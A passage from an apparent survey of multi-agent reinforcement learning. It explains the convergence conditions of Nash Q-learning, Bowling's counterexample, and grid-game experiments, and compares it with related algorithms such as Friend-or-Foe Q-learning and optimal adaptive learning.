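At a saddle point σ, player i's strategy guarantees it a payoff of at least uᵢ(σ) whatever the others do, and the others' strategies prevent it from getting more. So its payoff is the most it can guarantee by itself, which is the quantity Littman used in minimax-Q. All saddle points of a game therefore give the same payoffs.

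Two familiar games show the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

| Game | Global optimal point | Saddle point |
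|---|---|---|
| Any common-payoff game | Always | Sometimes |
| Any two-player zero-sum game | Only if every outcome pays the same | Always |
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag | Both hunt hares |
| Chicken | None | None |

Chicken has no global optimal point because each driver does best when only the other swerves. It has no saddle point either. Each driver can guarantee a payoff of only 2, so a saddle point would have to give both drivers 2, and none of the three equilibria does.

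### The 1998 theorem and Bowling's counterexample

The 1998 theorem assumed that every stage game has a Nash equilibrium of one of these two kinds, both under the estimated tables at every step of learning and under the true Nash Q-values, Q\*. The assumption allowed the kinds to mix, so a state's stage game could have a global optimal point at one step and only a saddle point at the next.

The proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction towards Q\*. Write P for the update and ‖Q − Q\*‖ for the largest difference between corresponding entries of two sets of tables. The lemma was

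‖PQ − PQ\*‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q\*‖.

*Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gave a game with three states that violates it. The players start in s₀, where they receive nothing and move to s₁. There each chooses between two actions, and they then move to s₂, where all rewards are zero. The table below lists the true payoffs at s₁ and a set of estimates, where ε is any small positive number and the row player's payoff comes first.

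| Joint action at s₁ | True payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 1, 1 | 1 + ε, 1 + ε |
| Top, Right | 1 − 2ε, 1 + ε | 1 − ε, 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 + ε, 1 − 2ε | 1, 1 − ε |
| Bottom, Right | 1 − ε, 1 − ε | 1 − 2ε, 1 − 2ε |

The true game is a prisoner's dilemma. Bottom is always better than Top for the row player and Right is always better than Left for the column player, so the only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), where each player gets 1 − ε. It is a saddle point, because a player who stays there gets 1 + ε if the other deviates.

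Every estimate is off by exactly ε, which is enough to reverse both players' preferences. Top is now always better than Bottom, and Left is always better than Right. The only equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives each player 1 + ε and is a global optimal point. Both tables therefore satisfy the 1998 assumption.

The true value of s₀ is γ(1 − ε) for each player. Bowling sets the estimate there to γ, which is γε too high. The largest error in the tables is ε. The update replaces the estimate at s₀ with γ(1 + ε), which is 2γε too high. If γ is above 1/2, this exceeds the previous largest error. For example, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the true value of s₀ is 0.81 and the estimate moves from 0.90 to 0.99. The largest error rises from 0.1 to 0.18, whereas the lemma allows at most 0.09. If γ is below 1/2, the largest error falls, but it is still twice what the lemma allows.

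Bowling wrote that Hu and Wellman's proof dealt with the cases where the true game has a global optimal point or the estimated game has a saddle point, but missed the case where the true game has a saddle point and the estimated game has a global optimal point. The reverse combination also breaks the lemma. Swapping the two columns of the table gives an example, in which the estimate for s₀ ends up 2γε too low. Bowling's proposed repair excludes both combinations by requiring that the stage games, true and estimated, either all have global optimal points or all have saddle points.

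The counterexample refutes the lemma, but Nash Q-learning still converges in this particular game. The entries at s₁ depend only on the rewards there, so they converge to the true payoffs from any initial values. Once they are all within ε/2 of those payoffs, both players' preferences are correct, the computed equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), and the entry at s₀ converges to γ(1 − ε).

### Why Nash values jump

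Bowling argues that general-sum games are difficult because a small change in the Q-values can cause a large change in a state's equilibrium value. The change can be larger than in his example. Suppose that the true payoffs at s₁, in the same order as before, are (10, 10), (−0.1, 10.1), (10.1, −0.1) and (0, 0). The only equilibrium is the last outcome, and each player gets 0. If every number changes by 0.1, the payoffs can become (10.1, 10.1), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (−0.1, −0.1). The only equilibrium is then the first outcome, and each player gets 10.1, so the equilibrium payoff has changed by 101 times as much as any entry in the table.

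Raising the payoffs in the first outcome and the temptation to deviate from it can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so a low discount factor does not solve the problem in general.

A single learner never faces such a jump. When two of its actions are almost equally good, an error of 0.1 may make it choose the worse one, but it then loses very little. In a general-sum game, the player who switches actions also loses little, but the switch can change the *other* player's payoff by any amount. This can't happen at equilibrium in a zero-sum game, because the other player gains exactly what the first one loses.

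Lowering the payoffs in a game can even raise its Nash values. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Lowering the 5 to 2 and the 1 to −1 makes cooperation the better action for both players and raises each one's equilibrium payoff from 1 to 3. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) had to rule this out for a variant of Nash Q-learning that only lowers its estimates, so it used Hu and Wellman's two conditions, under which lowering payoffs can't raise an equilibrium payoff.

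### The 2003 theorem

The theorem that Hu and Wellman published in 2003 applies to any finite number of players. It assumes that

1. the players visit every combination of a state and a joint action infinitely often;
2. the learning rates for each entry meet the same two conditions as in ordinary Q-learning;
3. one of the following holds throughout learning:
   - *the global condition*: every stage game, at every state and every step, has a global optimal point, and the players update with their payoffs there;
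   - *the saddle condition*: every stage game, at every state and every step, has a saddle point, and the players update with their payoffs there.

Under these assumptions, the tables converge with probability one to the Nash Q-values of an equilibrium of the stochastic game.

The third assumption includes Bowling's repair, since it requires all the stage games to be of one kind. It also specifies which equilibrium the players use, which matters because a game with a global optimal point can also have worse equilibria. If the players in the stag hunt update with the stag equilibrium at one visit and the hare equilibrium at the next, the value of the state changes from 4 to 3 although no entry in its table has changed, so no contraction argument could work.

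The stag hunt also shows that the theorem can guarantee different results for the same game. The stag hunt meets the global condition if the players always use the stag equilibrium, and the saddle condition if they always use the hare equilibrium. If the relevant condition held throughout learning, the players would learn a value of 4 with the stag equilibrium and 3 with the hare equilibrium.

### The proof for two players

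The main step is to show that the Nash operator, which replaces a stage game by the players' equilibrium payoffs, cannot enlarge differences. Take two versions of the stage game at some state, with payoff tables Q = (Q₁, Q₂) and Q̂ = (Q̂₁, Q̂₂), and suppose that no entry differs by more than d between them. Let σ be the equilibrium that the players select in Q, and τ the one they select in Q̂. Write Q₁(σ) for player 1's expected payoff from σ according to Q₁. The aim is to show that

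Q₁(σ) − Q̂₁(τ) ≤ d.

Exchanging Q and Q̂ then gives the bound in the other direction, and the argument for player 2 is the same.

**If both are global optimal points**, then

Q₁(σ) − Q̂₁(τ) ≤ Q₁(σ) − Q̂₁(σ) ≤ d.

The first inequality holds because τ gives player 1 its highest payoff in Q̂. For the second, Q₁(σ) and Q̂₁(σ) average payoffs over joint actions with the same probabilities. The two payoffs for each joint action differ by at most d, so the averages do too.

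**If both are saddle points**, then

Q₁(σ₁, σ₂) − Q̂₁(τ₁, τ₂) ≤ Q₁(σ₁, τ₂) − Q̂₁(σ₁, τ₂) ≤ d.

The first inequality follows from two changes. Player 2 switches from σ₂ to τ₂ in Q, which cannot lower player 1's payoff because σ is a saddle point of Q. Player 1 switches from τ₁ to σ₁ in Q̂, which cannot raise player 1's payoff because τ is a Nash equilibrium of Q̂. The second inequality again compares two averages with the same probabilities.

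The same inequalities explain Bowling's counterexample. The bound on Q₁(σ) − Q̂₁(τ) requires either that τ is a global optimal point of Q̂ or that σ is a saddle point of Q. If σ is only a global optimal point and τ is only a saddle point, neither condition holds, and player 1's payoff can be far higher at σ than at τ.

The rest of the contraction argument is the same as for Q-learning. If two complete sets of tables differ by at most d in every entry, the new targets differ by at most γd.

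What remains is the noise in the sampled targets. For this Rawat, whose version of the proof writes out the global case, uses a stochastic-approximation lemma from Hu and Wellman's paper. It requires two things: the sampled update must be a contraction towards Q\*, and on average it must leave Q\* unchanged. The second requirement holds because

Qᵢ\*(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Nashᵢ(Q\*(s′)),

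where the sum runs over next states. This is simply what it means for Q\* to contain the values of an equilibrium.

To see roughly how the lemma works, suppose that γ is 0.9 and no entry is off by more than 10. Every target is then off by at most 9 on average, so after enough visits every entry is within, say, 9.1 of its true value. From then on the targets are off by at most 8.19 on average, and the errors shrink again. The same argument can be repeated indefinitely, so the errors converge to zero.

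The 2003 conditions are enough for convergence to Nash Q-values, even though they cover only the tables that the players meet while learning and Bowling's version also covered Q\*. Under the global condition, each player's equilibrium payoff is the largest entry in its own table. The updates are therefore the same as if they used a maximum over joint actions. That update rule is a contraction on all tables, so the tables converge to its one fixed point. Because there are finitely many joint actions, at least one at each state must be best for everyone infinitely often during learning. That joint action is still best for everyone in the limit, so the limit has a global optimal point at each state and consists of Nash Q-values. A similar argument works for the saddle condition, with the minimax value in place of the maximum.

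The inequalities apply to each player separately, so the players need not all be of the same type. One group could always get its highest payoff while the rest always get the most they can guarantee, as long as no player changes groups. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) extends the theorem to "mixed points" as well as global optimal points and saddle points, for players who care about both risk and expected reward.

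### How much the theorem guarantees

In two classes of games, the players can be sure before they start that they will meet the conditions. In a two-player zero-sum game, if all the tables start at zero, every stage game is zero-sum and so has a saddle point. In a common-payoff game, if the players start with identical tables and use the same learning rates, every stage game is common-payoff and so has a global optimal point. The players must also always select the best equilibrium. But minimax-Q already converged in the zero-sum case, and in the common-payoff case the players could simply run Q-learning on joint actions.

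Outside these classes, the conditions are hard to rely on because they apply to the estimated tables. Bowling pointed out that a table that satisfies the assumption may no longer satisfy it after the next update, and that every table must have the same property as Q\*, which is unknown. In his view, these limitations "prevent a real guarantee of convergence".

The prisoner's dilemma shows how easily this happens. Suppose the game ends once both players have chosen, all entries start at zero, and the step size is 1/k, so the first visit to a joint action sets its entries to the true payoffs. Suppose also that the players first try (Defect, Defect) and then (Defect, Cooperate). Their tables are now as follows.

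| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player's highest payoff is in the lower left and the column player's is in the lower right, so there is no global optimal point. There is no saddle point either, because the row player can guarantee 1 only by defecting, the column player can hold the row player to 1 only by defecting too, and the column player's payoff would then fall from 1 to 0 if the row player switched to cooperating. The initial table of zeros satisfied both conditions and the true game satisfies the saddle condition, but the theorem does not apply because this one intermediate table satisfies neither. To avoid such a table, the players would have to control the order in which they explore, and they would already need to know the payoffs to tell which orders are safe.

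It does no harm here because the equilibrium the players compute from this table, in which both defect, is also the equilibrium of the true game, and the remaining entries become correct at the first visit. The conditions are sufficient for convergence, but this game converges without them.

Random payoffs give a rough idea of how rarely games qualify, even at a single moment. Suppose every payoff in a two-player stage game is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. With two actions each, the row player's best outcome is also the column player's best with probability 1/4, so one game in four has a global optimal point. One in nine has a saddle point. With five actions each, the figures are one in 25 and about one in 16,000. Every state has to qualify, so with ten states and two actions per player, the odds are about one in a million for the global condition and one in 3.5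 billion for the saddle condition. Real games are not random, and their designers often build in shared or opposed interests. Still, a game needs an unusual payoff structure to qualify, and it has to keep qualifying as the estimates change.

Shoham and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2003. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that a game would satisfy the conditions throughout learning, and hard to verify at the outset that it would. They also found few natural examples other than zero-sum and common-payoff games. This last point is a little too strong for one-shot games, since the prisoner's dilemma has a saddle point and is neither zero-sum nor common-payoff. Any two-player game in which each player has an action that is always best for itself and worst for the other also has a saddle point. But in these examples, as in zero-sum games, the players get no more at equilibrium than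 they could have guaranteed alone.

There is another reason to think that the theorem has little bearing on truly mixed interests. A player's equilibrium payoff is the largest entry in its own table under the global condition, and the minimax value of that table under the saddle condition. In both cases, the player can update its values without knowing anyone else's rewards or computing a Nash equilibrium. Littman noticed this and used it to design a simpler algorithm in 2001. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only where the most demanding part of Nash Q-learning, keeping a table for every player and solving the resulting game, makes no difference to what a player learns.

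The theorem also concerns values, and accurate values are not always enough for players to choose good actions. They are enough for two players under the saddle condition, because if each player picks its half of a different saddle point, the combination is another saddle point with the same payoffs. Under the global condition, combining halves of different global optima can give both players much lower payoffs. For example, suppose two players get 2 each if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Both can learn that the state is worth 2 and still choose different actions every time.

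Researchers still use these conditions because they have found no better ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) adopts the 2003 assumption almost unchanged for games between large groups, calling it "classical". Results for other algorithms have often been limited to the same two extremes, pure opposition and pure common interest. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence for independent players who observe only their own payoffs, a much weaker requirement than Nash Q-learning's, but only for those two kinds of game.

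### When the conditions fail

If the conditions fail at any point, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, but learning may still converge. Hu and Wellman reported tests in which learning often converged even though the stage games violated the conditions. Other researchers later found games in which value-based methods cycle forever.

Nash Q-learning also converges in some games the theorem doesn't cover. If play can never return to a state it has left, the players can learn the values backwards from the end, as in Bowling's example. The last entries depend only on rewards, so they converge, and the entries for earlier states can then converge too. This works if every true stage game has a unique Nash equilibrium, because any equilibrium of a nearly identical game must then have nearly identical payoffs. The jumps described above occur only some distance from the true table, and the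 estimates eventually get closer than that. If states can recur, however, errors at one state can feed back into themselves, and something like a contraction is needed to stop them from growing.

Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo also avoided requiring special stage-game equilibria by studying games that last a fixed number of steps. They measured success by how far the players' policies are from equilibrium on average, so the policies need not converge to any single equilibrium.

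If the tables settle down, they contain the values of an equilibrium, provided that the selected equilibrium strategies settle down as well. In the limit, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium of every stage game, and the tables contain exactly the values those strategies produce. As explained earlier, stationary policies with this property form a Nash equilibrium of the whole stochastic game, whether or not the global or saddle condition ever held.

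The Q-tables can converge to values that no Nash equilibrium gives. Suppose a state leads to chicken, and the players' program alternates between the two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Each player's targets then alternate between 7γ and 2γ, and with a step size of 1/k the entries converge to 4.5γ. Drivers who tossed a public coin to decide who swerves would average 4.5 each, but no Nash equilibrium of chicken gives both players that payoff.

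After learning, players who know the game or have a simulator can check whether their policies are a Nash equilibrium. They compute how much each player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, and the policies are an equilibrium if no player could gain.

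## 2000 to 2020: what the grid-game experiments showed

Hu and Wellman published a first set of tests in *Experimental Results on Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2000). Their 2003 paper reports on two small grid games. Both games break the conditions of the convergence theorem, yet learning always converged in the first and only sometimes failed to converge in the second. The broken conditions therefore cannot explain the failures by themselves. The failures most likely occurred because the second game has several equilibria with different values.

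### The two games

Two players move on a 3 × 3 grid, with the cells numbered as follows.

| 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

Player 1 starts in cell 1 and player 2 in cell 3. At each step, both choose to move up, down, left or right. If they try to enter the same cell, they stay where they are, unless that cell is a goal they share. The game ends when either player reaches its goal, and if both arrive together, both get the reward.

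In grid game 1, player 1's goal is cell 9 and player 2's is cell 7, so their paths have to cross. In grid game 2, both players want to reach cell 8, and each starting cell has a barrier above it. A player who moves up from cell 1 or cell 3 gets through with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put.

Ashkan Zehfroosh and Herbert Tanner reused both games in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and a discount factor of 0.8. The values below are worked out for that version.

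In grid game 1, the shortest route takes four moves, so the most a player can get is 0.8³ = 0.512. Each player has six shortest routes, and 10 of the 36 combinations avoid a collision. Each of these 10 gives both players 0.512, so each is a global optimal point. Hu and Wellman found that the game has a single equilibrium Q-function, even though the players can reach its values in many ways.

In Grid game 2, the shortest route takes three moves and is worth 0.8² = 0.64. Only one player can take the safe starting route through cell 2. If player 1 moves right and player 2 moves up, player 1 gets 0.64. Player 2 gets through the barrier half the time and then arrives together with player 1, so its expected reward is 0.32. Zehfroosh and Tanner list this equilibrium and its mirror image. A mixed equilibrium brings the total to the three equilibrium Q-functions that Hu and Wellman reported.

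| First moves in grid game 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 right, player 2 up | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Player 1 up, player 2 left | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Each moves up with probability 0.18, and otherwise towards cell 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The mixed equilibrium is poor because the players collide in cell 2 about two times in three and have to start again. If they could toss a public coin to decide who goes through cell 2, each would expect a payoff of 0.48. This coin toss gives a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

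### What Hu and Wellman found

In grid game 1, learning converged consistently, although some of the stage games violated the theorem's conditions. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this can happen because the players have tried only some of the joint actions. For example, suppose the players are in cells 6 and 4, each directly below its own goal. If they have scored from there only separately, the stage game has no global optimal point until they first score together.

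In grid game 2 the violation is permanent. When player 1 moves right and player 2 moves up, player 2 gets less than its highest payoff, so this pair of moves is not a global optimal point. It is not a saddle point either, because player 1 would be worse off if player 2 moved left instead and caused a collision.

Hu and Wellman report that learning sometimes failed to converge in this game. Zehfroosh and Tanner give Hu and Wellman's success rate as 79%, and they ran their own algorithm 50 times to match the earlier experiment. No whole number of successes in 50 runs gives 79%, so the figure is probably an average over several sets of runs.

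The stage game at the start shows why the choice of equilibrium matters. The table gives its payoffs at two points in learning, with player 1's first. In the middle column, the players know what happens when they leave the start, but they still value a return to it at zero. In the last column, they have also learned the values of the equilibrium that favours player 1.

| First moves | Return to the start valued at zero | After learning player 1's favourite |
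|---|---|---|
| Right, left (collision) | 0, 0 | 0.51, 0.26 |
| Right, up | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.64, 0.32 |
| Up, left | 0.32, 0.64 | 0.32, 0.64 |
| Up, up | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.38 |

In the middle column, (right, up) and (up, left) are both equilibria, so the players have to choose one. If they keep selecting (right, up), player 1's entry for a collision rises towards 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. Once it passes 0.32, player 1 does better by moving right whatever player 2 does, so (up, left) is no longer an equilibrium and the early choice can become permanent.

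This is harmless if both players make the same choice. If each selects its own favourite, they end up like the drivers in chicken who both dare. Player 1's tables settle on the values in the last column and player 2's on the mirror image, so player 1 moves right, player 2 moves left, and they collide forever. More experience doesn't help, because after each collision player 1's target is 0 + 0.8 × 0.64, which is the value already in its table. In effect, each player treats the collision as a one-step delay before the other gives way.

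Even when players share a selection rule, small estimation errors may change which equilibrium Nash Q-learning selects, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The paper's convergence theorem covers games of limited length and uses a selector that fixes one equilibrium for each stage game. The selector breaks ties in favour of the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player. If this were the only criterion in grid game 2, it would favour the mixed equilibrium, which gives the worst-off player slightly more (0.33 instead of 0.32) but makes the players' combined reward almost a third lower.

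Hu and Wellman also compared Nash Q-learning with single-agent Q-learning. Learning in these tests was offline, so they evaluated the players' final strategies rather than the rewards earned during learning. They found that players were more likely to reach a joint optimal path with Nash Q-learning. Both players also did better when at least one of them used it than when both used single-agent Q-learning.

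Two single-agent learners can fail to coordinate in grid game 2. Suppose player 2 explores by moving up or left with equal probability at the start and plays well after that. Player 1 then learns a value of about 0.53 for moving right and 0.37 for moving up, so it prefers right. If player 2 learns against the same kind of exploration, it prefers left. Both have learned a good response to a partner who moves at random, but once they stop exploring, they collide every time.

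If player 2 is a Nash Q-learner, it can avoid the collision by selecting the equilibrium in which it moves up, but the two players still collide if it selects the equilibrium it prefers. The benefit to a single-agent partner therefore depends on how player 2 selects an equilibrium, as well as on keeping values for joint actions.

Hu and Wellman's online version of Nash Q-learning balanced exploration with exploitation, and performance improved. The balance matters when rewards count during learning, because a player who always explores at random keeps making moves it has already learned are bad.

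### Delayed Nash Q-learning

Zehfroosh and Tanner wanted a guarantee about a finite amount of learning. Their algorithm, Delayed Nash Q-learning, changes the original in three ways.

1. Every entry starts at the highest value any player could possibly get, 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.8. The players always follow an equilibrium of their current tables. They don't need random exploration, because joint actions they have rarely tried still have high values.
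2. The players change an entry only after they have collected m samples for that state and joint action. They then compare the average of the m targets with the current entry.
3. If the average is lower than the entry by at least 2ε₁, where ε₁ is a small tolerance, they lower the entry to the average plus ε₁. Otherwise they leave it alone.

Each change lowers an entry by at least ε₁, and no entry can fall below zero. The number of changes to one entry is therefore at most

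1 / [ε₁(1 − γ)].

With ε₁ = 0.06 and γ = 0.8, that is 83 changes. The tables must eventually stop changing, whether or not the stage games have special equilibria. It remains open whether the final tables give good strategies.

The theorem says that they do, under conditions like those for Nash Q-learning. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, each player's expected reward is at most 4ε below its Nash value, on all but about

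|S| |A₁| |A₂| / [ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸]

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. This kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The stated assumption is that each stage game has a global optimal point or a saddle point, and players may update with either. Read literally, this assumption has the same flaw as the 1998 theorem, because the kind of equilibrium could change during learning. Lowering an entry could then raise an equilibrium value, and the proof relies on that never happening. The guarantee therefore requires all the stage games to have the same kind of equilibrium.

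The algorithm converged to a Nash equilibrium in all 50 runs of both games, taking an average of 445,640 steps in grid game 1 and 485,460 in grid game 2. If the true success rate in grid game 2 were 79%, the chance of 50 successes in 50 runs would be less than one in 100,000, so luck does not explain the improvement. But Zehfroosh and Tanner compared their results with the published figure for Nash Q-learning instead of running both algorithms under the same settings. Their players also see the same rewards and hold identical tables, so they can't choose conflicting equilibria if they use the same selection rule.

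The theorem doesn't explain these results, because grid game 2 violates its assumption. The experiment also used m = 50, far less than the proof requires. With 72 pairs of positions, 16 joint actions, δ = 0.05 and the experiment's tolerance of 0.06, m must be more than 80,000, whether the 0.06 refers to ε₁ or to ε. With ε = 0.06, the bound on the number of bad steps is about 35 trillion, and even then a player could fall short by 4ε = 0.24, when the less favoured player in grid game 2 expects only 0.32. Raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9 would multiply the bound by 256.

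### An actor-critic method

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar avoided solving stage games altogether. Their algorithm, which they describe in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, is called ON-SGSP. Each player stores its own policy and a value for every player at each state. After each step it updates the values by

vⱼ(s) ← vⱼ(s) + c [ rⱼ + γvⱼ(s′) − vⱼ(s) ], for every player j.

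This part, the critic, estimates how good the current policies are. The actor adjusts the policy more slowly. It changes the probability of the chosen action by an amount that depends on the player's own surprise (the quantity in square brackets) and in a direction that depends on the sum of all the players' surprises. Like Nash Q-learners, the players must observe everyone's rewards.

Prasad and colleagues show that the stable resting points of this process are Nash equilibria, assuming that play keeps returning to every state under any policies. They acknowledge that the process could in principle stop at an unstable point, and they perturb the policies to prevent that. They give no bound on how long learning takes.

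They first tested the algorithm on a game with one state and a discount factor of 0.8.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **a₂** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **a₃** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

This game has two Nash equilibria. Both players can choose a₃ and get 1 each, or both can mix equally between a₁ and a₂ and get 1/2 each. Friend-Q is a simpler algorithm that Littman proposed in 2001. In 100 runs of 10,000 steps, the three algorithms ended as follows.

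| Outcome | Nash Q-learning | Friend-Q | ON-SGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose a₃ | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| Both mix a₁ and a₂ | 2% | 0% | 99% |
| No equilibrium | 95% | 40% | 0% |

Nash Q-learning did badly even though the true game has a global optimal point, where both players choose a₃. Ties probably explain much of this. If player 2 chooses a₃, player 1 gets 1 from any action. If the estimate for a₁ is even slightly higher than the one for a₃, player 1 prefers a₁, and both choosing a₃ is no longer an equilibrium. Only the mixed equilibrium is left, where the players' discounted value is 2.5 instead of 5, so a tiny error can halve the value they use in their updates.

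ON-SGSP had the best convergence record, finding an equilibrium in every run, but its players earned the lowest rewards. In 99 of 100 runs it found the worse equilibrium, and its players averaged about 0.505 per step with their final strategies. The two payoffs in every cell of the game add up to at least 1, so Nash Q-learners must have averaged at least 0.515 per player and Friend-Q learners at least 0.8.

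### From nine cells to 900

In a second test, two players on a 30 × 30 grid try to get close and stay together. They can occupy 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs of cells, and the reward is zero when they share a cell and falls steeply as they move apart. ON-SGSP brought them within a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million steps. Nash Q-learning brought them only within an 8 × 8 area after about 50 million steps, and its strategy was still changing. ON-SGSP ran 50 million steps in about 42 minutes. Nash Q-learning took nearly 50 hours because it had to solve a stage game at each step.

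Nash Q-learning's longer running time is a disadvantage. Medhin and colleagues avoid it with a version in which a player doesn't see the opponent's actions and doesn't compute an equilibrium at every step.

The difference in quality is harder to interpret. With up to five actions per player, each Q-table has about 19 million entries, so 50 million steps allow fewer than three updates per entry on average, and Nash Q-learning had barely begun to learn the game. Both players also receive the same reward, so the game does not test how the algorithms handle conflicting interests.

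Grid game 2 is small enough that one can work out every equilibrium value by hand, check whether the players have reached one of them, and trace a failure to a particular entry. On the large grid, Prasad and colleagues tracked the distance between the players, which shows whether they are doing well but not whether their strategies form an equilibrium.

All of these games have two players, so they don't test the slower equilibrium solvers that Nash Q-learning needs for three or more players. They also can't show what happens when some players work together against another.

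## 2001 to 2003: other ways to value the next state

Nash Q-learning's updates use only one number per player from the next state's stage game, the player's payoff at the selected equilibrium. Any other rule that gives each player one number can replace equilibrium selection, and researchers proposed three between 2001 and 2003. Friend-or-Foe Q-learning uses a maximum or a minimax value. Optimal adaptive learning uses a maximum and adds a way for players to coordinate. Correlated Q-learning uses the payoffs of a correlated equilibrium.

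### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

Under the conditions of Hu and Wellman's theorem, a player's equilibrium payoff is either the largest entry in its own table or the minimax value of that table. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, made this the basis of an algorithm. Each player decides before learning whether to treat the other as a friend or a foe. It then keeps a single table of its own values for joint actions, and updates it as in Q-learning with the target r₁ + γV₁(s′). For two players, Shoham and colleagues write player 1's value as

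- Friend: V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂);
- Foe: V₁(s) = the minimax value of Q₁(s, ·, ·), calculated as in minimax-Q.

A player assumes that a friend will help it get its best outcome and that a foe will do as much damage as possible. The player needs to see the other player's actions but doesn't need to see their rewards.

This algorithm converges in every game, given the usual step sizes and enough visits to every table entry. Each player's update is a contraction, for the reasons given for Q-learning and minimax-Q. No player's values depend on anyone else's table, so a small change in another player's preferences can't make those values jump. Littman later recalled that the convergence conditions developed for minimax-Q had helped prove that several other learning rules converge.

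Whether the result is an equilibrium depends on the game. Because convergence is certain, only the final tables matter. If both players use the Friend rule and their final tables have a global optimal point at every state, those points form a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game, and the values are correct. The same is true if both use the Foe rule and their final tables have a saddle point at every state. These conditions are easier to satisfy than those of the Nash Q-learning theorem, which also restrict every table during learning.

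Chicken has neither kind of point, and the results there depend on the labels.

| Row player's rule | Column player's rule | Values they learn | What they do | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 7, 7 | Both dare | 0, 0 |
| Foe | Foe | 2, 2 | Both swerve | 6, 6 |
| Friend | Foe | 7, 2 | Row dares, column swerves | 7, 2 |

With matching labels, the players learn wrong values and strategies that are not an equilibrium, but with opposite labels they happen to learn an equilibrium and its exact values. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge, but somebody has to choose suitable labels in advance, and it does not detect unsuitable ones.

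A player who follows the Foe rule's final strategy will average at least the value it has learned, whatever the other players do. The Friend rule does not guarantee this. Even when its values are right, the players may aim for different joint actions. In the one-state game where Friend-Q found no equilibrium in 40% of runs, the row player's highest payoff appears in five of the nine cells, and only one of those is also best for the column player.

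With three or more players, a player can have friends and foes at once, and its value becomes the most that the friends can guarantee against the foes. This value depends on whether the friends can correlate their actions. Suppose two friends each pick A or B while a foe tries to guess their choice, and the friends score 1 if they match and the foe guesses wrong. With a shared coin that the foe cannot see, they can guarantee 1/2 on average. If they randomise independently, they can guarantee only 1/4. The contraction argument works under either assumption, but a single linear program gives only the correlated value. A learner that uses this value will overrate the state if its friends cannot correlate their actions. The same difficulty arises for teams facing an adversary.

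### Optimal adaptive learning

In a common-payoff game, the Friend rule always gives the players the right values. The players must still choose the same best joint action, which can be hard even though their interests don't conflict. *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (Wang and Sandholm, 2002) gives an example with three players who each choose one of three options. Everyone gets 10 if all three choose the same option, 5 if all three choose different ones, and −20 if exactly two match.

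Three outcomes pay 10 and six pay 5. All nine are Nash equilibria, because any player who deviates alone leaves exactly two players matching. Players who respond to one another's past choices can therefore settle on an outcome that pays 5 and stay there. Wang and Sandholm say that no earlier method was guaranteed to reach 10, including fictitious play, in which players best-respond to the frequencies of others' past actions.

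Players can break ties with a convention, such as choosing the first of the best joint actions in alphabetical order. But a designer can't always impose a convention, and it can fail when rewards are noisy. If the noise is separate for each player, one might estimate the values of three equally good joint actions as 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0, while another estimates them as 9.8, 10.2 and 10.0. Neither sees a tie, so they don't apply the convention, and they choose different joint actions.

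Wang and Sandholm's algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, removes the inferior equilibria before the players try to coordinate. At each state, every player builds a "virtual game" in which the joint actions with the highest Q-value have a payoff of 1 and all others have a payoff of 0. In the example, the outcomes worth 10 become worth 1, and the rest become worth 0. If all three players have chosen different options, each gets 0 whatever it does, so it no longer has a reason to keep its choice. Once one player happens to match another, the third player's best response is to match them too, which gives all three a best outcome.

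The players coordinate in the virtual game using a version of adaptive play, which the economist Peyton Young published in 1993. Each player remembers the last m joint actions at the state, draws k of them at random and chooses a best response to the others' actions in that sample, breaking ties at random. The random samples let the players escape cycles, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side.

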